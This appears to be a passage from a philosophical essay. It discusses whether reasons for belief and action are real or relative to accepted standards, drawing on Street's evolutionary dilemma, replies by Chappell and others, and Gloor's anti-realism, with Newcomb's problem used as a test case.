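Induction seems better placed. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures who keep getting their inductions wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Expecting tigers to keep behaving like tigers helped people survive because the expectation was usually true. This gives someone who is a relativist only about action a reason to trust beliefs about tigers more than intuitions about boxes, though it won't persuade Iris, who expects the pattern of deaths to end. But it explains only why our predictions tend to be true, not how we could know that people *ought* to predict this way. Street accepts this and rejects realism about reasons for belief too. The evidence for evolution then counts as evidence only relative to standards that people accept, so her argument, like the relativist's, has force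 only for people who share those standards. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) defends realism about reasons for belief against both sides of her dilemma.

Realists have replied to the original dilemma in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, grants that evolution has profoundly affected our normative judgements, but denies that this tells us much about which theory of normativity is correct. Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, says that a realist needn't convince a sceptic from neutral premises, since we all have to start from what seems true to us. He quotes Parfit's example of a despot who demands that we show a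 clock to be right without assuming anything about the time. We couldn't, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

Chappell's reply seems fair for judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that agony is bad and that Iris reasons badly. It helps much less with Newcomb's problem, where people's starting points conflict. Carla and Edith can each check their own starting point only against itself. If both trust their starting points, at least one of them is wrong on the realist's view, and nothing in Chappell's reply would help her find out.

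### Living without realism

According to *Against Irreducible Normativity*, an essay by Lukas Gloor, giving up realism changes little in practice. People who do so can still want their beliefs to fit together, follow logically from premises they accept, and agree with what they observe. The thought of a drowning child can move them as much as before. They treat these principles as their own starting points and give up only the idea that the principles have further authority. Gloor accepts that this position undermines itself by the realist's standard of justification, but replies that the dispute is about whether to use that standard.

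A commenter on *Realism and Rationality* made a similar point about induction. People who find induction obvious will use it whether or not they are realists, and being a realist makes a difference only where the answer isn't obvious. This seems right about tigers, and also about Carla and Edith, who are both confident and will go on choosing as they do.

It is less clear for someone who is undecided about the boxes. If she is a realist, decision theorists' preference for two boxes in the 2020 survey may be evidence that two-boxing is correct. If she is a relativist, their opinions should influence her mainly to the extent that they reason as she would after more thought. An opponent of realism, in another comment on Garfinkel's post, describes treating life advice this way. The commenter ignores the career choices of martial arts fighters, whose personalities are too different, but learns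 from the choices of similar people. An undecided relativist could therefore reasonably give the survey less weight than an undecided realist would.

The realist and the relativist may also disagree about when to stop thinking. Suppose that both consider every argument and still favor neither choice. The realist can choose at random, but she has to allow that she may have chosen irrationally. The relativist may decide that her standards don't settle the matter and that there is nothing left to get wrong. Gloor challenges realists to say how norms could extend beyond what is self-evident and still be the same for everyone. A commenter on his essay replies that many realists already appeal to convergence, the idea that people who reasoned well enough would agree. The undecided realist could then look for the answer they would agree on, but philosophers have argued about the boxes since 1969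 and have not converged.
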